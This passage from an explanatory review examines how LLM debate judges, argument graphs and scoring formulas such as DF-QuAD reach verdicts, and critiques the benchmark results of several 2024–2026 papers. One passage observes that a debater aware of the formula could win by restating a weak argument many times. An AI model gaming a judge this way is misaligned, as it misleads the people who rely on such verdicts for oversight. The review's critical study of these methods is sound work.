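The quotation check added almost nothing to ColMAD's score, which was 86.20 with the check and 86.15 without it when Llama was the judge. That difference is far smaller than the variation between runs. Removing the debaters' confidence estimates and self-criticism as well lowered the score to 85.58. In the main results from Chen, Niu and colleagues, the consensus method scored 85.50 with the same models and judge, yet they describe 85.58 as still far better than the rival methods.

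The check probably made so little difference because the judge could already look up the requirements itself. The check also couldn't catch the fake evidence that the team describes in competitive debates, because that evidence came from debaters misinterpreting the requirements, which a text search can't detect.

A theoretical argument in the same study suggests why checking evidence could still matter. Chen, Niu and colleagues treat competitive debate as cheap talk, a game in which players can send any message without penalty. They derive V = R(X₀), where V is the judge's worst-case error rate and R(X₀) is the lowest error rate it could achieve from the debaters' initial answers and reasons alone. In the worst case, the judge learns nothing from the debate because what the debaters say is unrelated to the truth. Quotation checks restrict what debaters can say, since they can't get the label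 for words that aren't in the source. This restriction is weak if the source is long enough to contain passages that support each side.

### Running the claim

Khan and colleagues expect debates in other fields to need other kinds of evidence, such as simulators in mathematics or experimental data in physics. For software, a debater can offer a counterexample that anyone can run. In a debate about a shop's returns program, for example, the critic might say that the program rejects an item delivered on 6 March and returned on 5 April, exactly 30 days later. If someone enters those dates and the program prints "late", the critic is right about what the program does. The judge then doesn't have to verify that claim by reasoning, which weak judges often fail to do.

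The run doesn't show that "late" is the wrong output, because that depends on whether the shop's terms count the thirtieth day as "within 30 days". If the program prints "in time" instead, this counterexample has failed, but another might succeed.

An argument in ordinary language must be translated into formal rules before a logic engine can check it. Galitsky's *Discourse Based Argumentation Analysis for LLM Verification* presents a system that does this, ValidArgLLM, and illustrates it with medical diagnoses. A language model first proposes a diagnosis, then turns medical knowledge and the patient's description into strict rules, which always hold, and defeasible rules, which usually hold but give way to stronger arguments. A logic engine computes which conclusions survive. If the model diagnosed gout but the engine derives immune arthritis, the system treats the model's answer as a likely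 hallucination, meaning a claim that the model's own reasoning doesn't support.

The engine applies the rules exactly, but a language model writes them. One rule in Galitsky's gout example classifies joint inflammation as asymmetric if it is not symmetric. The engine extends the programming language Prolog, where "not" normally means "cannot be proved". If a patient's record never mentions the joints, the engine could infer asymmetric inflammation and, given high uric acid, conclude that the patient has gout.

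A translation can also reverse the direction of an inference. In another example, a patient needs antibiotics for pneumonia because an X-ray shows an infiltrate, a shadow on the lung. Galitsky writes a rule by which the infiltrate suggests pneumonia, but the general recipe that follows makes supporting statements depend on the main statement. Pneumonia then suggests an infiltrate, and the X-ray can't count as evidence for the diagnosis. The recipe also enters the diagnosis as a fact that holds even without the X-ray, so the engine would start from the claim it is supposed to test.

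A reader can at least find such mistakes, because the rules are written out. Unless someone checks them, it is unclear what a match or mismatch means. The same model produces the answer and the rules, so a false medical belief can appear in both and make them agree. If they disagree, the error may be in the translation, not the answer. In the kettle case, if the model translated "within 30 days" as "within 30 days of the order", the engine would apply that rule correctly and conclude that the return was late.

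Galitsky tested ValidArgLLM on three collections of 1,000 question-and-answer pairs, after inserting an incompatible detail into half the pairs. GPT-5 alone detected these details with F1 scores of 0.49 to 0.61. Adding ValidArgLLM raised the scores to 0.68 to 0.77. A further version, which weights statements by their role in the text, scored 0.67 to 0.80.

These gains are less impressive than they look. A program that flagged every pair would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67, and the lowest scores with ValidArgLLM are no better than that. Wrong answers were also far more common in the test than in the original collections, where Galitsky puts the rate below 1%. A check that caught 80% of wrong answers and falsely flagged 20% of right ones would have an F1 of 0.80 on the balanced test, but if only 1% of answers were wrong, about one in 26 of its flags would be correct.

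### Describing the judge's policy by rules

A supervisor may also want to know how a judge tends to decide across many cases. Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, present two algorithms that try to describe this in readable rules. They tested the algorithms on judges that label prompts as harmful or harmless, not on judges of debates.

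The first algorithm, CLoVE, explains a single decision. A separate language model suggests reasons for each possible label and condenses them into short concepts. An existing method called LIME then alters the text and measures how the judge's output changes, to identify the words that most affected the decision. Finally, another language model call checks whether those words support each concept, and CLoVE discards the concepts they don't support.

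In one case, the judge wrongly labelled a question about how to cut the heads off fish for cooking as harmful. CLoVE's explanation was that the judge chose "harmful" because of "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", despite the "culinary context" and "genuine inquiry". The second half of this explanation is useful because it shows a developer which exception the judge's criteria lack.

GloVE, the second algorithm, combines many such explanations into a general policy. It groups similar concepts and asks a language model for labels that could cover each group. A program called FactReasoner then estimates the probability that each concept implies a proposed label. GloVE keeps the label that the most concepts imply and merges only the concepts whose probability of implying it is above a set threshold. After several rounds, it produces rules of the form "harmful if X, despite Y". The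 guarantee that a merged concept still reflects the original ones weakens because each round multiplies it by the threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, the combined factor after five rounds is 0.59.

Gajcin and colleagues write that CLoVE verifies that its concepts are enough to flip the judge's decision, but the published algorithm never removes a concept and runs the judge again. It checks only whether a concept fits the important words. For example, "stabbing" fits both "violent language" and "crime fiction", but the judge may have reacted to only one of them. A method that looks for important words would probably also miss a debate judge's preference for the first speaker or the longer speech, since neither preference depends on a particular word.

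The team tested the general rules by measuring fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules give the same label as the judge. Each cell in the table gives GloVE's fidelity first, then that of GELPE, an earlier method that builds its rules from individual words.

| Test set | Granite Guardian as judge | LlamaGuard as judge |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 / 0.61 | 0.93 / 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
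| HarmBench | 0.98 / 0.34 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.57 / 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 / 0.56 | 0.70 / 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 / 0.22 | 0.97 / 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.63 |

GloVE did clearly better than GELPE for Granite Guardian, but for LlamaGuard it had the higher fidelity on only one of the seven sets. The highest figures, on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, are the least informative about how a judge decides. Those sets consist of harmful requests, so a single rule calling everything harmful would match a competent judge nearly every time. XSTest is more demanding because it includes safe questions that sound dangerous, and GloVE's rules disagreed with the two judges there in 26% and 40% of cases.

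Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants in their study struggled to understand the rules, and that faithful rules may be harder to follow than simple ones. The team gave 18 colleagues rules from either GloVE or GELPE and asked them to predict the judge's label for ten XSTest prompts. Those with GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time and those with GELPE's 58%, which is not a significant difference, but participants rated GloVE's rules as more useful (p = 0.04). No group worked without rules, so the study can't show whether either set helped.

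### Imitating the judge's internal computation

GloVE's rules are a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates a complicated one, based on the judge's inputs and decisions. In *Latent Debate*, Chen, Yin and Toni (2026) instead build a surrogate from numbers inside the model and arrange them as an argument graph. The method involves only one model, and no arguments are made in words. "Debate" describes how the model's intermediate calculations lean towards different answers.

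The method covers questions that a model answers with "true" or "false". A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. The researchers take the hidden states for the last few tokens of the prompt at every layer except the final one. They convert each into probabilities for "True" and "False", using the same table of numbers that the model uses to choose its next word. They rescale the result to a number between −1 (false) and 1 (true) and use this as the argument's initial strength.

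Within each layer, arrows run from left to right, and the rightmost arguments are linked from the lowest layer to the highest. An arrow counts as support if the two arguments lean the same way and as an attack if they don't. The following formula gives each argument its final strength:

σ = tanh(E) + wτ(1 − tanh|E|)

Here τ is the argument's initial strength and E is the sum of the final strengths of the arguments pointing to it. The function tanh maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. The weight w reflects how much deleting that token changes the meaning of the sentence. If w is 1, an argument that starts at −0.5 and receives 0.1 from an opposing argument ends at about −0.35. The sign of the last argument, at the top right of the graph, is the surrogate's answer.

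Chen, Yin and Toni compared these answers with the models' own on six sets of 500 claims. They report average agreement of 97% for Llama 2 13B, 94% for Mistral 7B and 86% for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are slightly higher than the averages of the six results for each model, so the table uses recalculated averages. It also includes two simpler surrogates: a majority vote of all the hidden states, and the top-right hidden state alone, with no graph.

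| Model | Argument graph | Majority vote | One hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 96.6% | 90.0% | 95.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.4% | 90.8% | 97.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.6% | 80.0% | 87.0% |

For two of the three models, a single hidden state predicts the answer better than the whole graph does, which is unsurprising because that state is one layer away from the model's output. High agreement therefore can't be evidence for the attacks and supports in the graph, since a surrogate without any of them agrees about as well.

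Chen, Yin and Toni reply that a single state imitates only the output, whereas their graph also represents the model's internal structure. The graph uses real hidden states, but its arrows don't follow the model's connections. The model computes each hidden state from the states of that token and all earlier tokens in the layer below, but most of the graph's arrows link states within the same layer, where the model has no connections. The token weights come from a separate program that compares sentences, which the model doesn't use.

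The same problem affects any surrogate, including a set of rules that imitates a debate judge. Suppose a judge always picks the longer speech, and in 97 of 100 debates the longer speech is also the only one that quotes the contract. A surrogate that picks whichever side quotes the contract will agree with the judge in those 97 debates. A supervisor who trusts that figure will conclude that the judge bases its verdicts on evidence. The three debates where the surrogate and the judge disagree would expose the mistake, and so would a test that lengthens one speech without adding evidence.

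The equivalent test for an argument graph would alter a hidden state that is decisive in the graph, then check whether the model's answer changes as the graph predicts. The agreement scores don't involve altering hidden states. Chen, Yin and Toni say in their impact statement that the methods are "not meant to serve as definitive explanations of model reasoning".

The graph may be more useful for flagging possible errors. The researchers trained a small classifier to detect false answers from features of the graph, such as the number of attacks and how widely the initial strengths vary. Its average AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.79 for an existing detector that uses the model's internal numbers directly. Disagreement in the middle layers was the strongest sign of an error. The classifier needs access to the model's internals and examples with known answers, and nobody appears to have tried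 it on debate verdicts. If it worked there, a developer could use it to choose which verdicts a person should review, even if the graph doesn't accurately show how the judge reached them.

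## Can a formula compute the verdict from a graph of arguments?

Some systems use a fixed formula instead of a judge to compute the verdict from a graph of arguments. A language model still writes the arguments, but anyone who has the graph can repeat the calculation and get the same result. In *Latent Debate*, by contrast, the graph only imitates an answer that the model gives anyway.

In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) call such a system an argumentative language model and use it to label claims true or false. One model writes both sides, so this isn't a debate between models, but a developer could apply the same formula to arguments from one.

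### Three steps from a claim to a verdict

Freedman and colleagues illustrate the method with the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The language model Mixtral calls this false both when asked directly and when it reasons step by step. In the argumentative version, Mixtral first writes one argument for the claim, that Kepler's works were once controversial, and one against it, which begins with the lack of precise historical records. The model may decline to write an argument if it finds none convincing. In a deeper version, it also writes one argument supporting and one attacking each of these arguments.

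Next, the model gives each argument a base score, here 0.85 for the supporter and 0.70 for the attacker. It is told to score how confident it is that the argument is compelling, considering both its relevance to the claim and its truth. Because one number covers both, a reader can't tell whether a low score means the argument is false or irrelevant. The claim's own base score is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's confidence in the claim.

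The result is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, written ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩. A is the set of arguments, including the claim. R⁻ lists which arguments attack which, R⁺ lists which support which, and τ gives every argument a base score between 0 and 1. The framework is called "bipolar" because it has both attacks and supports. Freedman and colleagues allow only trees, in which exactly one path of arrows leads from each argument to the claim.

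In the last step, a gradual semantics turns the base scores into final strengths. Freedman and colleagues use one from 2016 called DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate). An argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base score as its final strength. For any other argument, the formula first combines the strengths v₁ to vₙ of the arguments on each side:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − vₙ)

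F is 0 if a side has no arguments. Let s be the combined strength of the supporters, a that of the attackers, and τ the base score of the argument in question. Its final strength σ is then

σ = τ + (1 − τ)(s − a) if s > a

σ = τ − τ(a − s) if a > s

σ = τ if a = s

Stronger support moves the argument part of the way from its base score towards 1, and stronger attack moves it part of the way towards 0. The system labels the claim true if its final strength is above 0.5.

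If the Kepler claim starts at 0.5, the supporter leads by 0.15, so the claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575 and the system accepts it. A reader who thinks "controversial" is very different from "banned" might lower the supporter's strength to 0.60. The attacker then leads by 0.10, the claim's strength drops to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.45, and the system rejects it.

With a neutral claim and one argument on each side, the formula only picks the side with the higher score. It matters more in deeper graphs. Suppose the claim in the kettle case is that the return was in time, with a base score of 0.5. The argument that 29 days had passed since delivery supports the claim and scores 0.70. The argument that 32 days had passed since the order attacks it and scores 0.80. The clause that starts the period on delivery attacks the 32-day argument and scores 0.90. (In the graph drawn earlier,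 the clause also supported the first argument, but a tree allows only one of these arrows.) The clause reduces the 32-day argument to 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.08, and the claim ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.08) = 0.81. If the clause turns out to be from outdated terms and someone deletes it, the 32-day argument returns to 0.80 and the claim falls to 0.45.

### What a correction is guaranteed to do

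Freedman and colleagues prove that any single correction to a DF-QuAD graph can move the claim's strength in only one direction, which the user can know in advance. They call an argument "pro" if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and "con" if the number is odd. The delivery clause is a pro argument because it attacks an attacker.

Under their first property, base score contestability, raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising that of a con argument never increases it. The second, argument relation contestability, is the same guarantee for adding a new argument. In one of their examples, Mixtral wrongly rejected a claim because of a con argument with a score of 0.9. If a user spots the fallacy in that argument and lowers its score to 0.5, the verdict changes to true. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) presents an interactive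 program in which users can make such changes and add their own arguments.

The guarantee concerns the direction of a change, not its size, and "never lowers" includes no change at all. If a claim already has a supporter with a strength of 1, for instance, further supporters add nothing. Freedman and colleagues also consider a second formula, the quadratic energy model, for which they state stricter versions of both properties. It subtracts the summed strengths of the attackers from those of the supporters to get a balance E, and then computes

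σ = τ + (1 − τ)h(E) − τh(−E)

where h(x) is x²/(1 + x²) for positive x and 0 otherwise. Under this formula, every correction moves the claim at least a little, as long as no score is exactly 0 or 1.

Even then, the verdict may not change. In the published Kepler example, the claim's final score is 0.75, not 0.575. With the same two arguments, DF-QuAD gives 0.75 only if the claim started at about 0.71, so the model rated it as more likely true than false before DF-QuAD applied the arguments. Lowering the supporter's score to 0.60 would leave the claim at 0.64, which is still accepted. The reader would have to lower the supporter's score to about 0.41 to reverse the verdict.

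The properties also hold for bad corrections. A user who wrongly lowers a sound argument's score moves the verdict just as predictably, but in the wrong direction. Contesting a verdict is useful when the user can spot a fallacy or knows the facts, but many people who ask a model whether Spain banned Kepler's works ask because they don't know.

### Accuracy, and where it comes from

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. TruthfulClaim covers common misconceptions, StrategyClaim requires several steps of everyday reasoning, and MedClaim comes from medical exam questions. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts, averaged over seven models from 2023 and 2024, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o mini. Each graph has one supporter and one attacker. In the "confidence alone" column, the model only rates its confidence in the claim, and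 a rating above 50 out of 100 counts as "true".

| Claims | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Confidence alone | Graph, claim starts at 0.5 | Graph, model scores the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulClaim | 72.4 | 74.3 | 72.4 | 66.6 | 73.6 |
| StrategyClaim | 66.4 | 67.7 | 65.4 | 59.6 | 66.1 |
| MedClaim | 60.4 | 62.3 | 59.1 | 55.1 | 58.1 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs comparably to chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering. This is roughly true of the last column, but when the claim starts at 0.5, so that only the arguments count, accuracy is 7 to 8 points below chain of thought. The larger GPT-4o, tested only on MedClaim, scored 85% when it answered directly, 83% with a graph in which it scored the claim, and 74% with a graph in which the claim started at 0.5.

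Comparing the last column with "confidence alone" shows how little the arguments contribute. They add 1.1 points on TruthfulClaim and 0.7 on StrategyClaim, and subtract 1.0 on MedClaim. In the more accurate version, then, the verdict depends mostly on a number that the model gives for the claim as a whole, without giving a reason. The graph displays that number, so the explanation is honest, but in many cases it shows only that the model already rated the claim as likely to be true.

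### Arguments from several models

One model may leave out an argument that another would produce. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses three small open models, each of which writes up to three arguments about a claim. It merges the results into one tree and gets the base scores from GPT-4o mini. DF-QuAD computes the verdict as before.

The best version was 83.7% accurate on TruthfulClaim, 80.4% on StrategyClaim and 73.3% on MedClaim. GPT-4o mini, which rated the arguments in the graph, reached 80.2%, 79.4% and 76.0% on its own, so adding the graph helped on two sets and hurt on the third. Here too, the model's rating of the claim itself was the largest factor. Letting GPT-4o mini rate the claim as well as the arguments raised accuracy by 13.3 points on average. Without that rating, the best results were 71.5%, 69.5% and 58.0%.

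Ng and colleagues also compared the formula with a neural judge. Two of the small models debated each claim, one defending the correct label and the other opposing it, and GPT-4o mini picked the winner. On TruthfulClaim, the judge was right 84.2% of the time when Llama defended the correct label against Phi, but only 59.4% when the roles were reversed, so its accuracy depended heavily on which model defended the correct label. The formula was right 81.8% of the time using a graph of arguments from the same two models. This is slightly below the judge's better result, but in practice nobody could assign the correct label to Llama without already knowing the answer.

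### A judge that compares arguments in pairs

Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues object to scoring arguments one at a time. In *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), they argue that isolated scores follow no consistent scale and don't account for overlap between arguments, and that a model finds it easier to say which of two arguments is stronger. Their system has a judge model compare every supporter with every attacker of the same claim. From the results, it estimates a competitive strength θ for each argument, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which argument i beats argument j with probability

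θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ)

The strengths add up to 1. The system averages each argument's θ with its base score and then applies a DF-QuAD-type formula.

With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the comparisons beat fixed base scores in 14 of 15 combinations of model and claim set, by 4.2 points on average. But asking the judge directly, without any arguments, was more accurate. Llama 3.3 70B then answered 76.0% of the medical claims, 81.0% of the strategy claims and 81.6% of the misconception claims correctly. When it both wrote and judged the arguments, the full system scored 69.0%, 75.8% and 79.4%. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that the extra arguments add noise for large models, which reason well step by step.

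Adding a second level of arguments to the trees sharply cut the 70B model's accuracy, to 56.0%, 58.2% and 63.0%, well below its accuracy with fixed base scores on trees of the same shape. Wadhwa and colleagues warn that errors can grow as they pass up the tree, which may have happened here.

### Competing answers, and removing one argument at a time

Many questions require choosing between several answers instead of judging one claim. In *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), several copies of a model act as experts. Each proposes an answer, and they write arguments for and against the proposals. Another call to the model supplies the base scores. The formula then evaluates a separate tree for each answer, and the system selects the strongest answer.

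To find out what a particular argument contributed, the program cuts the arrow from that argument and recalculates. For an argument x in the tree for answer m, the impact is

Δ(x) = σ(m) − σ(m without x)

In the kettle graph, the delivery clause has an impact of 0.81 − 0.45 = 0.36. A positive impact means that the argument helped the answer, and the argument with the largest impact mattered most. Calculating the impact is an exact test of a judge's statement such as "A won because of the delivery clause". Jin and colleagues rightly distinguish impact from a reason that a model writes after the fact.

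The test used seven sets of questions and three GPT-4o mini experts. The system was compared with four baselines in which the same model answered once or by majority vote over three attempts, each with either a plain or a more elaborate prompt. The system beat the best baseline on four sets, tied on one and lost narrowly on two. Its largest gain was on questions about misconceptions, where it scored 88.2% against 82.6%. Compared with choosing the answer with the highest base score, the formula corrected more answers than it spoiled on six of the seven sets.

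Jin and colleagues acknowledge that such calculations show how the system reached an answer, but not whether the answer is right. They therefore add a neural judge, which reads a shortened transcript without the scores and rates the answers itself. If the judge rates another answer highest and is confident enough, the program looks for a single arrow whose removal would make that answer win. It removes the arrow if doing so brings the scores closer to the judge's ratings without changing the graph too much.

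This brings back part of the problem that the graph was meant to solve, because the judge's own reasons stay hidden. The program removes the argument because doing so produces the judge's verdict, not because someone found the argument false. In practice the override made little difference, changing accuracy with DF-QuAD by at most half a point on any of the seven sets.

### Corrections that carry over to other cases

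When a user of the original method corrects a graph, this fixes only one verdict, and the model may make the same mistake on the next claim. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) addresses this with ArgEval, a system that builds one graph per decision in advance and reuses it for every case.

One study used the DF-QuAD formula to score treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model wrote arguments for and against each of nine treatments, based on clinical guidelines, and gave each argument a condition, such as the patient being in poor general health. For a new patient, the model extracts the relevant details from the patient's description. A program then removes the arguments whose conditions don't hold, and DF-QuAD scores the treatment from those that remain.

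In the main demonstration, Dejl and colleagues examined one patient for whom the system had ranked two unsuitable treatments, a course of radiotherapy and surgery, too highly. They adjusted the base scores for the radiotherapy and clarified two descriptions so that the model would recognise when a tumour's location ruled out surgery. Across all 360 invented patients, the share of scores that matched the expert-approved recommendations rose from 80.1% to 87.8%, the same share that the language model had achieved without any graph.

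The matching rule is lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe recommended" and 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended", so a treatment that scores exactly 0.5 matches all three. The gain is still real, because a separate measure of how well the system ranked the treatments, on which 1 is perfect, also improved, from 0.965 to 0.978. But it is less surprising given how the 360 patients were made up. They are all the combinations of five characteristics, and a third of them have a tumour in the same place as the patient whose case Dejl and colleagues corrected, so a bad correction would spread as widely as a good one.

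Mistakes in building the shared graphs also affect the verdicts computed from them. All versions of ArgEval used the same formula and guidelines, but their match rates ranged from 44.3% to 88.2%. The versions differed in the language model, the depth of the graph and whether the model scored the treatment itself.

### How far "faithful by construction" reaches

Dejl and colleagues describe explanations drawn from such graphs as "faithful by construction". Freedman and colleagues made a similar argument in 2024, comparing their graphs to a decision tree, whose rules are both the explanation and the procedure. The graph is a completely faithful explanation of how the verdict follows from the base scores, and no neural judge's written reasons fully meet that standard. In the Kepler example, the graph and its scores fully explain how 0.85 and 0.70 became 0.575.

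But a neural model produced the 0.85. Labels giving an author or a date can shift a judge's verdict without appearing in its explanation, and they may shift base scores too, since the same kind of model assigns those by answering a similar question. If some irrelevant feature lowered the supporter's score from 0.85 to 0.60, the verdict on the neutral Kepler claim would flip, and the graph would show the new score but not what caused it. The attacker's 0.70 also looks odd, since a lack of precise records is hardly evidence that Spain did not ban the books.

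The model's choice of arguments is also hidden. If the model omits the delivery clause in the kettle case, the graph is tidy but gives the wrong verdict, and no calculation on it can reveal the omission. An outsider can notice the omission only if they know about the clause from another source.

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) state the claim more carefully in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, where they describe the prediction as "faithful, by construction, to the arguments and scores determining the verdict". This is accurate, but it does not explain why the model chose those arguments and scores.

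Pairwise comparison narrows the guarantee further, because it puts a neural judge at every point where arguments meet. In the main experiments of Wadhwa and colleagues, each claim has one supporter and one attacker. If the judge compares them once, the Bradley–Terry calculation gives the winner a strength of 1 and the loser 0. These strengths are then averaged with the base scores, so the winner can't end up weaker than the loser, whatever the base scores were. If the claim starts at 0.5, the judge's single choice therefore settles the verdict, unless the winner's base score was 0 and the loser's was 1.

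Wadhwa and colleagues defend their method by saying that they use one model to write the arguments and another to judge them, so the judge never scores its own work. They concede that judge models can still be biased or sensitive to the wording of their instructions. Ng and colleagues also use an outside scorer, and show it giving two apparently invented arguments scores of 0.05. Using a separate judge protects against a model's bias towards its own text, but not against mistakes that both models share.

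### When many weak arguments beat a strong one

The formula itself can also go wrong by letting several weaker supporters outweigh one strong attacker. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has five supporters with a strength of 0.5 each, against one attacker with a strength of 0.9. The supporters combine to 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.969, which is more than 0.9, so the claim ends at about 0.534 and the system accepts it. The system would also accept the claim with only four supporters.

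This is reasonable if the five arguments are independent, just as five separate witnesses who are each half believable can together make a good case, but not if they are five wordings of the same point. Counted once, at a strength of 0.5, that point would lose to the attacker, and the claim would fall to 0.30. The original method avoids this problem because each argument has at most one supporter and one attacker. Later systems allow more, and language models often repeat themselves. In those systems, a debater who knew the formula could win by restating one mediocre argument enough times.

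Jin and colleagues recognise that near-duplicates push strengths towards their limit, so they discard arguments worded too similarly to others in the graph. Ng and colleagues tried merging similar arguments from different models, but accuracy fell by 0.8 points on average. Repetition did no visible harm in their tests, perhaps because the models had no reason to exploit it. A similarity filter would also miss arguments that are worded differently but rest on the same mistaken assumption.

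Two formulas can give different verdicts on the same graph. Suppose a neutral claim has two supporters at 0.5 and an attacker at 0.9. DF-QuAD combines the supporters to 0.75, less than the attacker's 0.9, and gives the claim a score of 0.425, so it is rejected. The quadratic energy model adds the supporters to get 1.0, more than 0.9, and gives the claim a score of 0.505, so it is accepted. Both calculations are exact and repeatable, but the graph gives no reason to prefer one formula over the other.

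Freedman and colleagues found in 2024 that the two formulas were about equally accurate, but their graphs were too small to show how the formulas differ. When a neutral claim has one argument on each side, both formulas accept it exactly when the supporting argument has the higher score, so their accuracy on these graphs was identical for every model. As with the voting rules for debaters, a designer has to choose the formula before seeing the arguments, because otherwise the choice of formula can determine the verdict.

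### Can anyone rely on the base scores?

If the formula is sound and the arguments are complete, the quality of the verdict depends only on the base scores. Researchers have mostly tested the scores indirectly, by checking whether they lead to correct verdicts. Freedman and colleagues defended this approach in 2024, arguing that the strength of an argument is subjective, so human ratings would vary too much to serve as a standard.

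*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways to obtain the scores. The simplest is to ask the model for a number. The other three have the model write ten versions of a text and measure how much the versions agree, on the theory that a model's output varies more when it is unsure. Across 36 combinations of model, claim set and graph, asking for a number was either the most accurate method or not significantly worse than the best. The study used small models and ran each test once.

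Accuracy can depend heavily on how the arguments are scored. With GPT-4o mini on TruthfulClaim, using one argument on each side and a neutral starting score for the claim, accuracy was 74.8% when the model scored the arguments directly. It was 51.2%, close to guessing, with eccentricity, one of the agreement methods. When GPT-4o mini also rated the claim itself, accuracy with eccentricity rose to 72.2%, even though the argument scores were nearly worthless, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

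Even useful scores have no fixed meaning. In *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which applies argument graphs to decisions about AI-generated metadata (descriptions of data), the final strengths are "comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities", so a strength of 0.73 does not mean a 73% chance of being right. The agent that writes an argument also scores it, while an argument added by a human reviewer always starts at 0.85. The system uses a different formula, under which an argument with nothing for or against it ends up between 0.50 and 0.73, so even a base score of 0 gives a strength of 0.50.

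Freedman and colleagues went further in 2026 and trained a model to give better base scores. Each claim starts at 0.5, so its verdict depends on the arguments alone, and the system can answer "uncertain" if the final strength falls in a middle range. Training compares the final strength with the correct label, counting true as 1, uncertain as 0.5 and false as 0. It then works backwards through DF-QuAD to adjust the scores. The team also proposes a penalty for giving different scores to paraphrases of the same argument:

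(1/n) Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²

Here t₁ to tₙ are the scores of n paraphrases and t̄ is their average. This addresses one source of arbitrariness, since wording alone shouldn't make an argument stronger. A further training stage rewards the model that writes the arguments when its arguments lead to the correct verdict. On two sets of claims, the trained system beat earlier argument-based methods and was competitive with models that answer directly.

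A scoring model trained on the final label could learn to recognise true claims, then give high scores to arguments that support them and low scores to arguments that attack them, regardless of quality. This is possible because the model's input includes the claim and whether the argument supports or attacks it. The verdicts would be accurate and the arithmetic correct, but the base scores would reflect the model's prediction about the claim rather than the strength of the arguments. The paraphrase penalty wouldn't prevent this, because all paraphrases could get the same wrong score. Ratings from people who don't know whether the claim is true could reveal the problem, if enough of them agreed on what makes an argument strong.

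## Do judges agree more when they rate pairs of arguments than when they rank a whole debate?

In *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026), a neural model reads two arguments at a time and scores only how strongly the first attacks the second, from 0 to 1. A fixed rule then uses these scores to rank all the arguments in the debate. The arguments have no base scores, so they all start out equal.

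### Six judges and 300 debates

The team built StructDebate, a dataset of 7,000 short arguments that five language models wrote on 50 motions, such as abolishing the minimum wage. In the 50 "pool" debates, the models wrote 40 arguments per motion independently of one another. In each of the 250 "multi-turn" debates, one model wrote 20 arguments, alternating between the two sides.

Six other models served as judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 Chat. In the first condition, they read the whole debate and ranked the arguments themselves. In the second, they did the same with a definition of the criterion that the rule is meant to capture. In the third, they only scored pairs of arguments, and the rule was used to turn those scores into a ranking.

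The team measured agreement between two judges with Kendall's tau:

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

P is the number of pairs of arguments that both judges put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. If one judge ranks three arguments X, Y, Z and another ranks them X, Z, Y, they agree on two pairs and differ on one, so tau is 1/3. The table also shows the average overlap between two judges' top three arguments.

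| Method | Tau, pool | Tau, multi-turn | Shared top three, pool | Shared top three, multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ranking | 0.337 | 0.309 | 38.5% | 41.0% |
| Direct ranking with the criterion | 0.393 | 0.064 | 20.8% | 25.1% |
| Pair scores and fixed rule | 0.623 | 0.626 | 50.9% | 48.7% |

Two judges who ranked the arguments directly put about two-thirds of the pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. With the rule, they agreed on 81%. In one debate of 20 arguments, an argument for requiring search warrants ranked anywhere from 5th to 20th in the direct rankings. With the rule, it ranked first for five judges and second for the sixth. Even with the rule, two judges shared only about half of their top three arguments.

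Telling the judges the criterion raised their agreement slightly in the pool debates and nearly eliminated it in the multi-turn ones. Misra and colleagues conclude that a clearer instruction isn't enough. They are probably right, but some of the responses may not have been valid rankings. In the pool debates, the judge furthest from the consensus was reportedly about 3,600 swaps away from it, although two orderings of 40 arguments can differ by at most 780 swaps.

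Part of the gain from pair scores may come from their number and not from asking about attacks. A judge gives 1,560 scores for a pool debate and 380 for a multi-turn debate, but only one response when it ranks directly, and combining many scores evens out random errors. Having judges say which argument in each pair is better would help to separate the two explanations, but the team didn't try it. Long lists may also be difficult for judges. In *Debatable Intelligence*, where judges rated one speech at a time, some models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

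### How the rule turns attacks into a ranking

Let Wᵢⱼ be the strength of argument i's attack on argument j. An argument k defends j by attacking one of j's attackers, and the strength of this defence, Dₖⱼ, is the sum of Wₖᵢ × Wᵢⱼ over all the arguments i in between. Every argument starts with a score s of 1, and the program repeats this update until the scores stop changing:

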